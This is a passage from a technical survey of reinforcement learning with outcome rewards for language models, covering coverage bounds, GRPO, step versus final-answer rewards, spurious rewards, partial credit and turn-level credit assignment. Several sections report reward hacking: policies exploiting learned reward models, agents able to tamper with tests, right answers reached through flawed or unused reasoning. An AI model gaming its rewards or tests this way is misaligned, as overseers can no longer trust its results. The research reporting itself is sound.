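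$$C_{\text{sa}} = \max_{t,s,a} \frac{d_t^{\pi}(s,a)}{d_t^{\mu}(s,a)}, \qquad C_{\text{traj}} = \max_{\tau} \frac{P^{\pi}(\tau)}{P^{\mu}(\tau)}$$

Here $d_t^\pi(s,a)$ is the probability that $\pi$ is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $t$, and $P^\pi(\tau)$ is the probability of the whole trajectory $\tau$. Low values of $C_{\text{sa}}$ and $C_{\text{traj}}$ mean good coverage. If the data come from trying random combinations on the lock, and the state is the number of the current step, the right choice makes up a quarter of the data at each step, so $C_{\text{sa}}$ is 4 for a policy that knows the combination. The complete combination has a probability of 1 in 4.3 billion, so $C_{\text{traj}}$ is 4.3 billion.

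The conventional view was that learning from final scores required coverage of whole trajectories. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that coverage of states and actions is enough when the final score is a sum of step rewards. Their method fits step rewards to half of the data by regression, fills in the missing rewards in the other half, and passes the result to any offline algorithm that needs step rewards. Suppose totals lie between 0 and 1 and the true reward function is one of $M$ candidates. With $n$ trajectories, and with probability at least $1-\delta$, the error in a policy's estimated value is at most a constant times

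$$T^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{sa}}\,\log(M/\delta)}{n}}$$

The proof has to account for errors that cancel. Suppose the fitted rewards are 0.3 too high along one route to a state and 0.3 too low along another. A continuation whose rewards are 0.3 too low cancels the first error but makes the second total 0.6 too low. The data contain both combinations, because what happens after a state does not depend on how the agent got there. Fitting the totals therefore reveals the errors, provided the data include the state often enough.

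Jia and colleagues conclude that if process rewards do better in practice, the cause is probably the algorithms rather than a basic lack of information in the final score. In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) calculate how much more data is needed when only the final score is available. If each step's reward is between 0 and 1, about $T^4 C_{\text{sa}}/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories are enough to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy, a factor of $T$ more than with step rewards. They prove that $T^4/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories can be necessary even with two actions, predictable transitions and good coverage, so the extra factor of $T$ comes from compressing $T$ scores into one.

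These results don't cover the lock because its score is a product, which is 1 only if every choice is right. For such rewards, Ren and Xie prove that an offline learner may need on the order of $2^T$ trajectories even when $C_{\text{sa}}$ is small. For example, if a lock has two choices per step, a random attempt makes the right choice at any given step half the time but opens the lock with probability $1/2^T$. Far fewer than $2^T$ random attempts will therefore almost certainly all fail, whatever the combination is.

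One can turn the lock's product into a sum by recording in the state whether all choices so far were right and giving the whole reward at the last step. But coverage then becomes poor, because in random data on the original lock, the state "all right so far" followed by the right last choice occurs only once in 4.3 billion attempts.

### What a sum can hide

Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that collect their own data. Their algorithm needs on the order of $C_{\text{cov}}T^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, multiplied by a measure of how complex the candidate reward and value functions are. The coverability, $C_{\text{cov}}$, is the lowest $C_{\text{sa}}$ that one dataset could achieve for all the policies under consideration at once. The bound is only about $T$ times that of a comparable algorithm with step rewards.

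But the agent has to choose its attempts carefully. In one of the paper's examples, the first step is worth 0.20, and the second is worth 0.20 for action 1 and 0.19 for action 2. In a wrong model, the first step is worth 0.00, and the second is worth 0.38 for action 1 and 0.39 for action 2. Both models predict a total of 0.39 for action 2. If the agent has only tried action 2, it may settle on the wrong model, conclude that action 2 is better, and never try action 1. Chen and colleagues avoid this by fitting rewards and values together, favoring models that predict a higher total. The true model predicts a total of 0.40 for action 1, so the agent tries that action.

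They also show that a single final score can be exponentially worse than step rewards, even with two steps and fully known dynamics. A hidden direction $v$ in $d$ dimensions determines the rewards, and the agent chooses a direction $a$ from a long list that includes $v$. The step rewards are

$$r_1 = \tfrac{1}{3}\big[\max(0,\, a\cdot v - b) + a\cdot v + 1\big], \qquad r_2 = \tfrac{1}{3}\big[1 - a\cdot v\big]$$

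The second reward shows how close $a$ is to $v$, so an agent that sees it can find $v$ by linear regression in about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. In the total, however, the terms with $a\cdot v$ cancel:

$$r_1 + r_2 = \tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3}\max(0,\, a\cdot v - b)$$

The directions are far enough apart that the last term is zero for every direction except $v$, so an agent that sees only the total must search the list, as with the lock. With $b = 2/3$, the list can contain $1.5^{d/2}$ directions, or about 640 million for $d = 100$. This agrees with the earlier bound, because coverability here is at least the number of directions.

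### What a pretrained model can supply

For language models, the two kinds of coverage are mostly the same. Jia and colleagues point out that if each action is a token and the state is the text so far, the last state contains the whole trajectory. Good coverage then requires the data, or the model that produces them, to give complete good trajectories a reasonable probability.

Pretraining can help with this. A model that gives the right choice a probability of 0.8 at each of the lock's 16 steps opens the lock with probability $0.8^{16}$, or about once in 36 attempts. Length still matters, since a 64-step lock would take the same model about 1.6 million attempts.

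Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, measure how well a model $\hat\pi$ covers a target policy $\pi$ by

$$\text{Cov}_N(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi) = P_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

This is the share of the target's responses that the model is at least $N$ times less likely to produce than the target is. They prove that sampling about $N$ responses and keeping the best succeeds if and only if this share is low. They also show that training a model to predict the next token tends to make the share low. The training objective is logarithmic, so it heavily penalises a model for giving almost no probability to text in its training data.

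The guarantee is relative to the pretraining data, so those data must include good responses to the task. In a graph-reasoning experiment, the model's average fit to the data kept improving as training continued, but its coverage sometimes got worse. The theorem concerns choosing among samples, and the paper describes the role of coverage in reinforcement learning as less well understood.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) tested that role by rewarding models for producing a particular quotation. With a sparse reward, success depended strongly on how likely the model was to produce the quotation before training. Models that gave it too little probability, including the unmodified Qwen3-8B Base, did not learn to produce it.

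### Which step score is safe to maximise

An agent that can restart from an intermediate state can estimate how good an action is by trying it and seeing how the attempt ends. Jia and colleagues compared two scores that can be estimated this way. $Q$ is the expected final reward if the agent takes the action and then follows some reference policy. The advantage is $Q$ minus the reference policy's expected reward from the same state.

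They prove that maximising the sum of advantages leads to the best policy, whatever the reference policy is, while maximising the sum of $Q$ can lead to a worse one. Suppose going right earns 0.6 whatever the agent does next, while going left earns 1 after a good second action and 0 after a bad one. The reference policy goes right, and would choose the bad second action if it went left.

| Route | Final reward | Sum of $Q$ | Sum of advantages |
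|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.6 | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Left, good action | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | −0.6 + 1 = 0.4 |

The sum of $Q$ is higher for the right route because it counts the expected 0.6 twice. The advantages add up to 0.4, which is how much the left route gains over the reference policy.

### Replaying a run and reading its log

Zhang sets out when such a comparison measures an action's real effect. Suppose one saves the complete state before an action, runs the attempt once with action $a$ and once with an alternative $a'$, and uses the same rules for continuing and scoring both. The average difference in reward over many such pairs is then an unbiased estimate of

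$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[R \text{ after } a - R \text{ after } a' \,\big|\, \text{same state, same rules}\big]$$

Changing the alternative or the way of continuing changes which effect is measured. The saved state must also include everything that influences the outcome. Feeding the earlier text back into a language model does not restore the model's exact internal state or the files and servers that an agent has changed. Zhang recommends repeating identical branches to measure how much the results vary when nothing is changed.

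Without replay, a log of texts, actions and rewards may not even be enough to tell whether an action helps or harms. Zhang proves this with an abstract example of two worlds. One can picture an agent that either restarts a server or leaves it alone. A warning light is on half the time, and the agent sees it and restarts the server exactly when it is on, but the log does not record the light. Every attempt succeeds. The table shows what each action would lead to in each world.

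| Light | What the agent does | World 1: restart / leave alone | World 2: restart / leave alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Restarts | success / failure | success / success |
| Off | Leaves alone | success / success | failure / success |

In world 1, restarting is necessary when the light is on and harmless otherwise, so it raises the success rate by 1/2 on average. In world 2, restarting is unnecessary when the light is on and harmful when it is off, so it lowers the success rate by 1/2 on average. Both worlds produce the same log, in which half of the attempts include a restart and all succeed. More data of this kind can't distinguish the two worlds, but replaying the attempts with the other action would.

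Logs can be enough under stricter conditions. They must record everything that influences both the choice of action and the outcome, and both actions must occur in comparable states.

### When the reward differs from the instruction

All of these results treat the reward as the objective, so they bound how much a sparse reward can hurt learning, but not how much an underspecified one can. An agent that always reaches the goal by a spurious route has zero regret, and more data would not correct it, because the faithful route earns no more reward. Exact replay does not help either, because if an action makes a faulty check pass, replay correctly shows that the action raised the reward.

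In the maze, the reward depends only on the final square and not on the order of the moves, which makes the search easy but the reward ambiguous. Sixteen moves on an open grid can end on only 289 squares, so an agent that keeps track of its position can try them one by one and reach the goal within 289 attempts. Random moves would take about 334,000 attempts on average. If the reward also required the moves to follow the order in the instruction, but still came only at the end, the agent would face the combination lock, with one successful sequence among 4.3 billion.

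## From 2022: language models rewarded for correct final answers

A pretrained language model already succeeds at many tasks some of the time, unlike the parsers of 2018. Before any reinforcement learning, the base model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) solved 15.6% of the problems from AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition. When a model succeeds that often, a reward for the final answer can be enough for it to learn from.

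Researchers call this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) because a program can verify the answer. The trajectory is now the model's whole response, including its reasoning.

### Comparing attempts at the same question

Yao and colleagues run eight attempts per task and rescale the rewards, a practice that comes from group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO's predecessor, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network to predict the reward and uses the prediction as the baseline. This network is typically about as large as the policy and is hard to train because usually only the last token receives a reward. GRPO drops the network and uses the average reward of several responses to the same question as the baseline.

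For each question, the policy writes $N$ responses, which earn rewards $R_1, \dots, R_N$. The advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_N)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_N)}$$

Suppose two of eight responses are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} = 0.433$. Each correct response gets $0.75/0.433 = +1.73$ and each wrong one gets $-0.25/0.433 = -0.58$. GRPO applies a response's number to every token in it, so a mistake in a correct response gets +1.73 and a sound step in a wrong response gets −0.58.

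| Correct responses out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

GRPO gives hard questions more influence by dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If the policy answers a question correctly with probability $p$ and the group is large, the average update is $\nabla p / \sqrt{p(1-p)}$, ignoring any adjustment for response length. For a hard question, this lies between the REINFORCE update, $\nabla p$, and the maximum marginal likelihood update, $\nabla p / p$. Among the correct responses to one question, however, GRPO still favours those that are already probable, as both older methods do.

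The program often makes several updates from one batch of responses, so the policy gradually moves away from the one that wrote them. GRPO limits this movement with the ratio $\rho_{i,t}$, which is the current probability of token $t$ in response $i$ divided by its probability when the policy sampled it. With $T_i$ for the length of the response, the objective is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\min\Big[\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\Big]$$

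minus a penalty for moving too far from a fixed reference model. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, a token in a correct response stops receiving upward pushes once its probability has risen by 20%, and a token in a wrong response stops receiving downward pushes once its probability has fallen by 20%.

If all responses in a group are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. With success rate $p$, the chance that a group of $N$ responses contains at least one success is $1-(1-p)^N$. At a success rate of 1%, only about 8% of groups of 8 contain a success, compared with 15% of groups of 16 and 47% of groups of 64. The policy also learns nothing from questions it always answers correctly. DAPO, a variant of GRPO that *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses, keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer. This removes groups with zero advantages from the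 updates but does not help the policy solve the questions it always fails.

In *ContextRL*, Lu, Ma and colleagues (2026) try to recover some of these questions. Their policy answers questions about images. When all eight responses to a question fail, a larger model compares them with a full reference solution and reports the mistakes. The policy then tries again, given its failed response and the report. Training uses any good new response as if the policy had written it without this help. This method produced a successful response for 8.56% of all the questions in training.

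### Scores for answers and scores for steps

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) distinguishes errors in the final answer from errors in the reasoning. Outcome feedback was enough for accurate answers and needed fewer labels, but accurate reasoning required feedback on the steps or an approximation of that feedback. The paper generally recommends outcome feedback when a reliable and complete check exists.

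*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compared training reward models, which score solutions, on labels for each step and on labels for whole solutions. A large reward model supplied the labels for smaller ones, with 1 to 200 solutions per problem. Step labels produced better reward models at every amount of data. Among the labels for whole solutions, those from the large model worked better than those from checking the final answer. A final-answer check accepts solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning, although the paper notes that its mathematics dataset, MATH, may exaggerate this weakness.

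*DeepSeekMath* made the same comparison when training a policy with GRPO. A learned model scored each step, and each token's advantage was the sum of the rescaled scores of the steps that ended at or after it. With a 1.3-billion-parameter model, this worked better on both benchmarks tested than giving each response a single score. But good step scores are hard to obtain. *DeepSeekMath* cites an estimate that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a carefully annotated collection of solution steps, are wrong.

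*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to avoid step labels by training a model to judge whether a solution is correct and rewarding only the final verdict. Checking the steps helps the model reach the right verdict, so its judgements of individual steps also improve. This argument depends on the steps determining the outcome, so it is weakest for solutions that a final-answer check already misjudges.

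*DeepSeek-R1* returned to scoring answers. The team trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from a pretrained model without first showing it worked solutions. Rules compared mathematical answers with the reference, and test cases checked programs, though agents that can edit files may tamper with such tests. The model also received an equally weighted reward for putting its reasoning between the required tags. The team avoided learned reward models for these tasks because it had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training.

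Each training step used 16 responses to each of 32 questions. After 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million responses, accuracy on AIME 2024 had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%, and a majority vote over several responses reached 86.7%. The responses grew much longer, and the model began to check its work and try alternative approaches, although the reward did not measure either.

The reward also didn't depend on whether the reasoning was readable, and the model sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one response. For the final DeepSeek-R1 model, the team added training on readable examples and a reward for the share of words in the intended language. The language reward slightly lowered performance. For general requests, where no rule can check the answer, the team used learned reward models. It used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final stage, because longer training on them could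 lead to reward hacking.

### Right answers with flawed or unused reasoning

A response with flawed reasoning can earn the full reward, much as a spurious program can. In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, the policy had to count the horses in a picture. It missed one horse, counted a nonexistent one behind a fence, and gave the correct answer, four.

To measure how often responses reached the right answer through flawed reasoning, Lu and colleagues used a judge that saw the full reference solution, and kept its objections only when a larger model agreed. Human reviewers confirmed errors in 95.8% of the 1,000 responses they inspected. Of the roughly 230,000 responses from one pass through the training data, 8.9% had a right answer but flawed reasoning. About half of all responses failed the stricter check for any reason, so about 15% of the responses that a final-answer check would have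 rewarded had flawed reasoning.

Rejecting flawed responses improved the policy. When the judge saw only the final answer, average accuracy on eight benchmarks fell from 66.7% to 64.7%. In a separate experiment, Lu and colleagues trained the policy to imitate responses and varied the share of flawed ones. When that share rose from zero to 30%, accuracy fell from 63.1% to 61.3% on one visual mathematics test but hardly changed on a test of high-resolution images.

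Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, ask whether a model needs its written reasoning at all. Their first measure, causal importance of reasoning (CIR), cuts the reasoning off after each token and makes the model answer immediately. With $p_k$ for the probability of the model's eventual answer after $k$ of $T$ reasoning tokens,

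$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of how much two distributions differ. Here, each distribution gives the probability of that answer and the probability of any other. If the model's answer is already fixed before it starts to reason, CIR is near zero. If the answer's probability jumps from near 0 to near 1 halfway through the reasoning, half of the terms are near the maximum, and CIR is about half the maximum.

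The second measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), removes explicit statements of the answer from the reasoning and gives the rest to another model, GPT-4o mini, which predicts the answer once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two predictions agree and 0 otherwise, so a clear but mistaken argument can score 1, while vague reasoning usually scores 0.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 40 tasks such as geometry problems, matrix manipulation and small sudokus. Accuracy improved, but CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17, and 18 tasks ended with a CIR below 0.1. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. In the matrix task, the trained model often restated the operations without working out any intermediate matrix.

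They then trained the model to answer directly, without reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the model that answered directly was on average 5 points more accurate. On the other tasks, the model that reasoned was 18 points more accurate. So outcome rewards preserved useful reasoning mainly on tasks where the model needed it to find the answer.

Yu and colleagues raised CIR and SR with two changes to training. For eight tasks where both measures were near zero, they trained the model before reinforcement learning on reasoning written by a stronger model, with the answers left out. With 64 examples, CIR reached about 0.4 and SR about 0.65 by the end of reinforcement learning, while without examples both stayed below 0.1. Final accuracy also rose, from about 30% to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets of examples. The second change added SR or CIR to the reward,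 which improved both measures and kept accuracy about the same. A model could raise SR by copying the question into its reasoning, but the gains remained when they removed paraphrases of the question before scoring.

These experiments used models with at most 7 billion parameters, and the tasks that can be solved without written reasoning may differ for larger models. Unused reasoning isn't a failure if the instruction asks only for a number, but it becomes a problem when somebody reads it to decide whether to trust the answer.

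### Random rewards that raise scores

A rising score can also mislead about what the reward has taught. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five different rewards. Before this training, the model solved 49.4% of the 500 competition problems in the MATH-500 test.

| A response earns 1 if | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| its answer is correct | 29.1 |
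| its answer matches the majority of 64 earlier responses | 27.1 |
| its answer matches a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| a coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| it puts an expression in a box, as the prompt asks | 13.8 |

Other model families rarely benefited from the wrong, random or format rewards. The two OLMo2 models improved substantially only with correct answers, and Llama models often got worse with the weaker rewards.

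Shao and colleagues attribute much of the gain to the model's existing tendency to write Python code as part of its reasoning, although it could not run the code. Before training, 65% of its responses contained such code. These responses were right 60.9% of the time, compared with about 28% for the others. Training with random rewards raised the share with code to 95.6%. Making the model begin each response with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without any training, but lowered that of the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B by 19 points.

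A wrong label can still carry information, since it is often close to the right answer and the model has to produce a readable answer to match it. A reward assigned by coin toss carries no information, and its average effect should be zero because good and bad responses are equally likely to get a positive advantage. Shao and colleagues attribute the learning under random rewards to clipping. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token with probability 0.01 stops being pushed up once it reaches 0.012, but a token with probability 0.9 can rise to 1 without reaching the limit. Random rewards can therefore strengthen the model's existing tendencies. When they removed the clipping, the gain did not appear within 650 steps, although with other random seeds the score sometimes rose or fell by chance.

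*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) proposed a different explanation, that Qwen2.5 had seen the test questions and answers during pretraining. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of this inside the model. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a text is more predictable to a model. As training with wrong rewards continued, the answers to MATH-500 became more predictable to the Qwen model, while the full text of questions and answers became less so. In Llama and OLMo models, both the answers and the full text became less predictable.

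Yan and colleagues then restored parts of layers 18 to 20 to their state before the training. They considered a question memorised if the model had answered it wrongly before training and correctly afterwards. Accuracy on these MATH-500 questions fell from 98% to 86%. On LiveMathBench, a newer test without leaked answers that served as a control, accuracy stayed at 70%.

Yan and colleagues' criterion for a memorised question is weak, because it also fits any question the model learned to solve. In the same experiment, the original model answered 78% of these MATH-500 questions correctly, although by definition it had failed them all before. Many of the first failures may therefore have been due to chance. In another test, they suppressed the suspected memory circuit only when a detector found signs of memorisation, and the model kept 109 of its 128 new successes on MATH-500. The evidence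 for the circuit also comes only from Qwen models.

Memorised answers may still explain part of the gain. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models' training data, Shao and colleagues found a clear advantage for correct rewards, while the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues against memorisation because its training questions did not overlap with Qwen's listed training data, and attributes the effect of random rewards to clipping and changes in the model's randomness. But the model could still have memorised answers to the test questions. Both explanations could also be true, since clipping could strengthen a tendency to recall answers as well as a tendency to write code.

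How much a reward appears to help also depends on the starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue in an online critique that a trained model should at least beat the original model with a better prompt. According to *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a meaningless prompt alone raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 19.4 points, nearly as much as random rewards did. An experiment on a new reward therefore needs a well-prompted starting model, a random reward for comparison, a second model family and recent test questions.

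### Rare correct solutions

Strengthening what a model already does can also make its responses less varied. *DeepSeekMath* compared its model before and after reinforcement learning by sampling several responses per question. The most common answer was right more often after training, but the share of questions with at least one right answer among $k$ samples (pass@$k$) did not rise. Training had apparently made the model more reliable at producing solutions it could already find, without adding new ones.

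Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, show how training can even reduce the number of questions a model can solve in many attempts. The loop resembles the one in Guu and colleagues' parsers, where the programs that the search found first crowded out the rest. Suppose the policy answers a question correctly with probability $p$, and a rare kind of correct response has probability $\tau$. A group of $N$ responses produces an update but contains no example of the rare kind with probability

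$$(1-\tau)^N - (p-\tau)^N - (1-p)^N$$

The first term is the chance of missing the rare kind, and the other two remove the groups in which all responses are right or all are wrong. For $p = 0.5$ and $\tau = 0.01$, the result is 49% for groups of 2, 92% for groups of 8, 72% for groups of 32 and 8% for groups of 256. It is lower for small groups because they often produce no update, and for very large groups because they usually include the rare kind. The usual group sizes lie in between.

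An update whose samples include no rare correct responses tends to make those responses less likely. Probabilities must add up to 1, so when the sampled correct responses become more likely, the other responses become less likely on average, whether or not they are correct. Plyusov and colleagues simulated a policy with 128,000 possible actions, 10,000 of them correct. The total probability of the correct actions rose for every group size, but at intermediate sizes it became concentrated on a small fraction of those actions.

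Their remedy, F-GRPO, multiplies all advantages in a group by

$$\Big(1 - \frac{\text{number correct}}{N}\Big)^{\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 1$, a group with two correct responses out of eight keeps 75% of its advantage, and a group with seven keeps 12.5%. The policy therefore changes less on questions it already answers well. On mathematics tests, this scaling raised the average pass@256 of Qwen2.5-7B from 64.1% to 70.3% with groups of eight, without lowering the accuracy of single attempts.

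F-GRPO only slows the loss of variety among correct responses to a question. Unlike the smoothed weights of 2017, it does not change the balance among those responses. Neither method can distinguish a rare correct response reached by unusual but sound reasoning from one reached by a lucky guess, and pass@256 counts both.

### Partial credit and the choice to abstain

Giving partial credit for failed attempts seems like a simple way to learn from groups in which no attempt succeeds. Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) tested this on false mathematical statements in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*. They removed one condition from each of several thousand theorems and kept 4,707 statements that became false as a result. The model must either give a counterexample, an object that meets the remaining conditions but violates the conclusion, or answer NONE to report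 that it has not found one. A program checks each condition and the conclusion separately.

They first trained Qwen3-4B to imitate correct counterexamples, then applied GRPO with one of two rewards. Both rewards subtract 1 if the program cannot read the answer. Readable answers in the required format earn the following rewards.

| Answer | Sparse reward | Reward with partial credit |
|---|---|---|
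| Valid counterexample | 1 | 1 |
| Meets all conditions, but the conclusion holds | 0 | 0.35 |
| Meets half the conditions, but the conclusion holds | 0 | 0.225 |
| NONE | 0 | −0.20 |

The two models had almost the same success rate on 201 new false statements, 0.497 with the sparse reward and 0.502 with partial credit, but they failed in different ways. The model trained on the sparse reward answered NONE in 10% of cases, compared with 2% for the model trained with partial credit. The partial-credit model more often gave an object that met all the conditions but did not violate the conclusion.

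Every statement in this test was false, so answering NONE was always a mistake. Zouak and colleagues also tested the models on 347 true theorems, for which no counterexample exists. With the prompt used in training, the original model recognised 27% of them as true. After imitation training on false statements alone, it recognised none. Averaged over four training runs, the figure rose to 66% with the sparse reward and 33% with partial credit. When the prompt was a direct question about whether the theorem was true, the gap was much smaller, with 75% for the sparse reward and 71% for partial credit, and in one run it was reversed.

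Zouak and colleagues attribute the difference to the credit for satisfied conditions, which makes any readable attempt score higher than giving up with NONE. But their second reward also subtracts 0.3 for NONE. Even without the credit, a failed attempt in the right format would earn 0.10 and NONE would earn −0.20, so the experiment cannot show whether the credit or the penalty caused the difference.

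The sparse reward gives the full point whenever the conclusion fails, even if the object breaks one of the remaining conditions, so it also rewards spurious counterexamples. These made up about 9% of the sparse-trained model's test answers. Partial credit gives extra reward for meeting the conditions, but the share was no lower for the model trained with it, at about 11%.

GRPO can also make a small amount of partial credit count as much as a success. Zouak and colleagues used groups of four attempts. Suppose all four fail, but three meet half the conditions and one meets all of them. The first three each get a reward of 0.225, and the fourth gets 0.35. After GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, the best failure has an advantage of +1.73, the same as a single success would get among three equal failures. Making success worth much more than partial credit does not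 prevent this, because GRPO rescales each group separately.

Partial credit therefore speeds up learning, but unlike potential-based shaping, it can also change the best policy by rewarding a wrong answer more than an honest refusal. Anyone who adds it has to decide how much reward a refusal should get compared with a failed attempt, and then test the model on tasks where refusing is correct.

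## From 2024: dividing credit among the turns of an agent's run

GRPO assigns one advantage to a whole attempt, which is crude for a page of mathematical reasoning and even more so for an agent that browses, calls tools and writes code. Suppose an agent takes 64 turns, the average in the software-repair setup that Zhang cites, and edits the wrong file at turn 3 but does everything else sensibly. If half the attempts in the group succeed, this failed attempt has an advantage of −1, and the update lowers the probability of all 64 turns, including the good ones after the mistake.

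Sensible actions also occur in successful runs, so over many runs they should receive more credit than poor ones. But each run is slow and expensive, and tasks are getting longer. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models now succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours.

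Zhang also cites *RAGEN* (2025), in which agents that learned from one score per run fell into an "echo trap" and kept repeating safe actions, such as calling the same tool with the same parameters. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,547 papers on long tasks and found that, in both training and testing, a single pass-or-fail score becomes less informative as tasks lengthen, and researchers respond by creating scores for individual steps.

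Zhang's survey covers 69 papers from January 2024 to July 2026, of which 56 propose a way to divide credit. It sorts them by the unit that receives credit, which can be a token, a stretch of reasoning, a turn, or one of several cooperating agents. For agents, the usual unit is the turn. The survey also sorts them by the source of the credit, which can be further attempts from an intermediate point, a learned prediction of success, a language model's judgement, game theory, or a measure of information gained.

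### ALFWorld and WebShop

Researchers test many of these methods in the same two simulated environments. ALFWorld has six kinds of household task and describes the rooms in text. For example, an agent told to cool an apple and put it on a table has to find the apple, take it to the fridge and then carry it to the table. WebShop is an online shop where the agent searches, opens product pages and has to buy an item with the requested attributes. It gives a partial score for purchases that meet only part of the request, but the WebShop figures below are for full success.

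Zhang puts typical runs in both environments at 5 to 20 turns and 5,000 to 30,000 tokens. These runs are much shorter than software-repair runs, so one experiment can include thousands of them.

### A learned value for each turn

*ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) trains a second model, called a critic, alongside the agent. The critic learns from stored past runs to predict, after a given turn, how well the run will end. The agent uses these predictions as rewards for whole turns and learns from them which tokens to produce within each turn.

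The critic learns by temporal differences, which means that it compares its prediction at one turn with its prediction at the next. With $V(s_t)$ for the predicted final reward from state $s_t$, $r_t$ for any reward at turn $t$, and $\gamma$ for the discount factor, the difference is

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Suppose a run has three turns and succeeds. The critic predicts success with probability 0.3 at the start, 0.7 after the first turn and 0.6 after the second. Without discounting, the turns get +0.4, −0.1 and +0.4, so the second turn gets negative credit even though the run succeeded. If the third turn had made the run fail, it would get −0.6, and the first would still get +0.4.

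Zhang reports that Zhou and colleagues found that PPO with one reward per run failed to learn effective behaviour over several turns, while ArCHer succeeded. They tested ArCHer mainly on dialogue and did not compare it with GRPO. ArCHer also requires training a second model, the critic, whose predictions have to be good enough to help. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, quote results on ALFWorld for PPO, which also has a critic. With a 7-billion-parameter model, PPO succeeded on 80.4% of tasks and GRPO on 77.6%. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, PPO succeeded on 54.4% and GRPO on 72.8%.

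### Different actions from the same state

*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduced GiGPO, which needs no critic. Since GRPO already runs several attempts at each task, some of them pass through the same state and then take different actions. GiGPO collects all the steps that start from an identical observation and compares what happened afterwards. If $g_t$ is the discounted reward from step $t$ onwards, the step's advantage is

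$$A^{\text{step}}_t = \frac{g_t - \text{mean}(g)}{\text{std}(g)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation cover only the steps in that collection. GiGPO adds this number, times a fixed weight, to the ordinary advantage of the run.

Suppose fifteen attempts at the apple task reach a state where the agent is holding the warm apple. Five then go to the fridge, and three of these succeed. The other ten put the apple straight on the table and fail. If we ignore the discount, the mean return is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so each success gets $(1-0.2)/0.4 = +2$ and each failure gets −0.5. On average, going to the fridge gets +1 and going to the table gets −0.5.

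The average is right, but the individual numbers are still noisy. Two attempts that went to the fridge failed for some later reason, and they get the same −0.5 as those that skipped the fridge. The method also depends on states recurring exactly, which happens often in a simulated kitchen. But two software agents that have each edited a few files will rarely end up with identical files.

### How much likelier an action looks after success

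Another way to measure an action's contribution is to ask how much more often the agent takes it in runs that succeed. Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed this in 2019 as hindsight credit assignment. Let $\pi(a \mid s)$ be the probability of action $a$ in state $s$, and let $h(a \mid s, \text{success})$ be its probability among runs that go on to succeed. The ratio is

$$\rho(s,a) = \frac{h(a \mid s, \text{success})}{\pi(a \mid s)}$$

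A ratio above 1 means that the action is more common in successful runs than in general.

Tan and colleagues' method, HCAPO, estimates the numerator with the agent's own model. After a successful run, they put the outcome into the prompt and have the model recalculate the probability of each action it took. The model does not generate anything new, so this pass accounts for only 8.3% of training time. They average over the tokens of each action to get a hindsight score $h_t$. They then divide it by the average score of all $T$ actions in the run:

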